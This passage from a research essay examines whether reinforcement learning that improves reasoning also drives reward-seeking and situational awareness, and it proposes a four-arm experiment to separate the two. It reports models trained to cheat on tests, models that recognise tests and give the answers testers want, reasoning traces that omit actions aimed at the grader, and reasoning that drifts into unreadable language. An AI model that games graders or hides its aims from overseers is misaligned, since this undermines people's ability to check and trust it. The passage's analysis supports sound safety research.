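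Højmark and colleagues also examined copies of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that had learned to cheat on tests. When the original model believed that the grader preferred a behaviour, its own behaviour shifted by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 for the cheating copies. The extra training was meant to teach cheating, not logic, which again suggests that reward-seeking can grow without a matching improvement in reasoning.

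Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If a developer spreads 10,000 training attempts evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If the attempts are spread over 1,000 environments, the trick has only 10 chances. Working out what the grader rewards could help in all 10,000 attempts in either case. So could sound reasoning, which means varied training might strengthen both together.

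The evidence in *Physics of RL* comes from a simplified mathematical model, in which more varied training allowed reward-seeking to start out rarer and still dominate by the end. But reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate Højmark and colleagues' result with the open model Olmo 3, but did not find it in versions from before or after reinforcement learning. Differences in the amount or variety of training might explain this, but nobody has shown that they do.

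### An experiment to separate the explanations

Reasoning and reward-seeking could have increased together during o3's training. To separate their effects, researchers could train copies of one model in four ways, varying whether training improves logic and whether it rewards guessing what a grader wants. The table shows which copies should become more aware of their situation under each explanation, assuming only one is right.

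| Training | If better logic is the cause | If rewards for pleasing a grader are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Hard logic puzzles, scored by a perfect checker | more aware | no change |
| Easy tasks, scored by a grader with biases the model can guess | no change | more aware |
| Hard logic puzzles, scored by a biased grader | more aware | more aware |
| Easy tasks, scored by a perfect checker | no change | no change |

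All copies should start with the same facts about their training and use, since otherwise a better-informed copy could look like a better reasoner. The researchers should also measure reward-seeking separately with Højmark and colleagues' method, because a model might learn a lot about its grader without trying to score well with it.

A fifth copy of the model could learn logic by imitating proofs written by a program, without any rewards. If it became as good at logic as the copies trained by reinforcement learning, and just as aware, then reinforcement learning could not fully explain their awareness. Matching their logic scores this way looks feasible, since Huan and colleagues nearly did the same for mathematics.

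Soubki and colleagues' experiment is a small version of this design. They kept the arithmetic problems and the reward the same and varied only how useful it was to follow suggestions. It would also help if, as Sahoo and colleagues propose, every paper that reports better reasoning also reported its effect on situational awareness, much as drug trials report side effects.

Their best reply to the rival explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally. If none of the model's answers show a trait, *s* is zero for every answer, which makes Cov(ω, *s*) zero too. So a model must be able to reason about its grader before training can reward it for doing so. That ability could come from better logic, or from the better understanding of other minds that Zhou and colleagues found in reasoning models. Højmark and colleagues likewise expect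 more situationally aware models to discover reward-seeking more easily, even with the same amount of reinforcement learning.

Reasoning may therefore make reward-seeking possible, while training determines whether it spreads. This is compatible with Sahoo and colleagues' argument, since they deny that better reasoning must lead to catastrophe or that research on it should stop. But it also means developers could reduce the danger by improving their graders, without making their models worse at logic.

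### Whether better reasoning makes models safer

Better reasoning can also help a model detect that an instruction would have harmful side effects, or infer what a user meant by a badly worded request. It can make the model's work easier to check. If a model can prove in Lean that a program meets its specification, nobody has to trust the model's judgment on that point.

Sahoo and colleagues argue that one of these benefits, greater consistency, is also a danger. In their view, language models are poor deceivers because they contradict themselves, so making them more consistent would help them maintain a false story. That is plausible, especially for a deception that lasts for months. But consistency also makes an honest model easier to test, because its current answers better predict its later ones.

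Written reasoning gives overseers another way to check a model. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the late version of o3 often wrote openly about choosing between keeping its promise and satisfying the grader. But in their tests for reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of records and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed some of those actions. Models also sometimes recognised a set-up as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. Sahoo and colleagues add that penalising a model for mentioning a test may teach it to stop mentioning tests without making it less aware of them.

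Training that improves a model's reasoning can also make that reasoning harder to read. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, found that models' written reasoning drifts into strange or seemingly meaningless language when reinforcement learning teaches them kinds of reasoning they couldn't already be prompted to do. Koller also proved that developers can't limit this drift without limiting the reward a model can expect to earn. An overseer who wants to know why a model kept its promise has to be able to read its reasoning, even though a computer can check a finished proof however strange the reasoning behind it.
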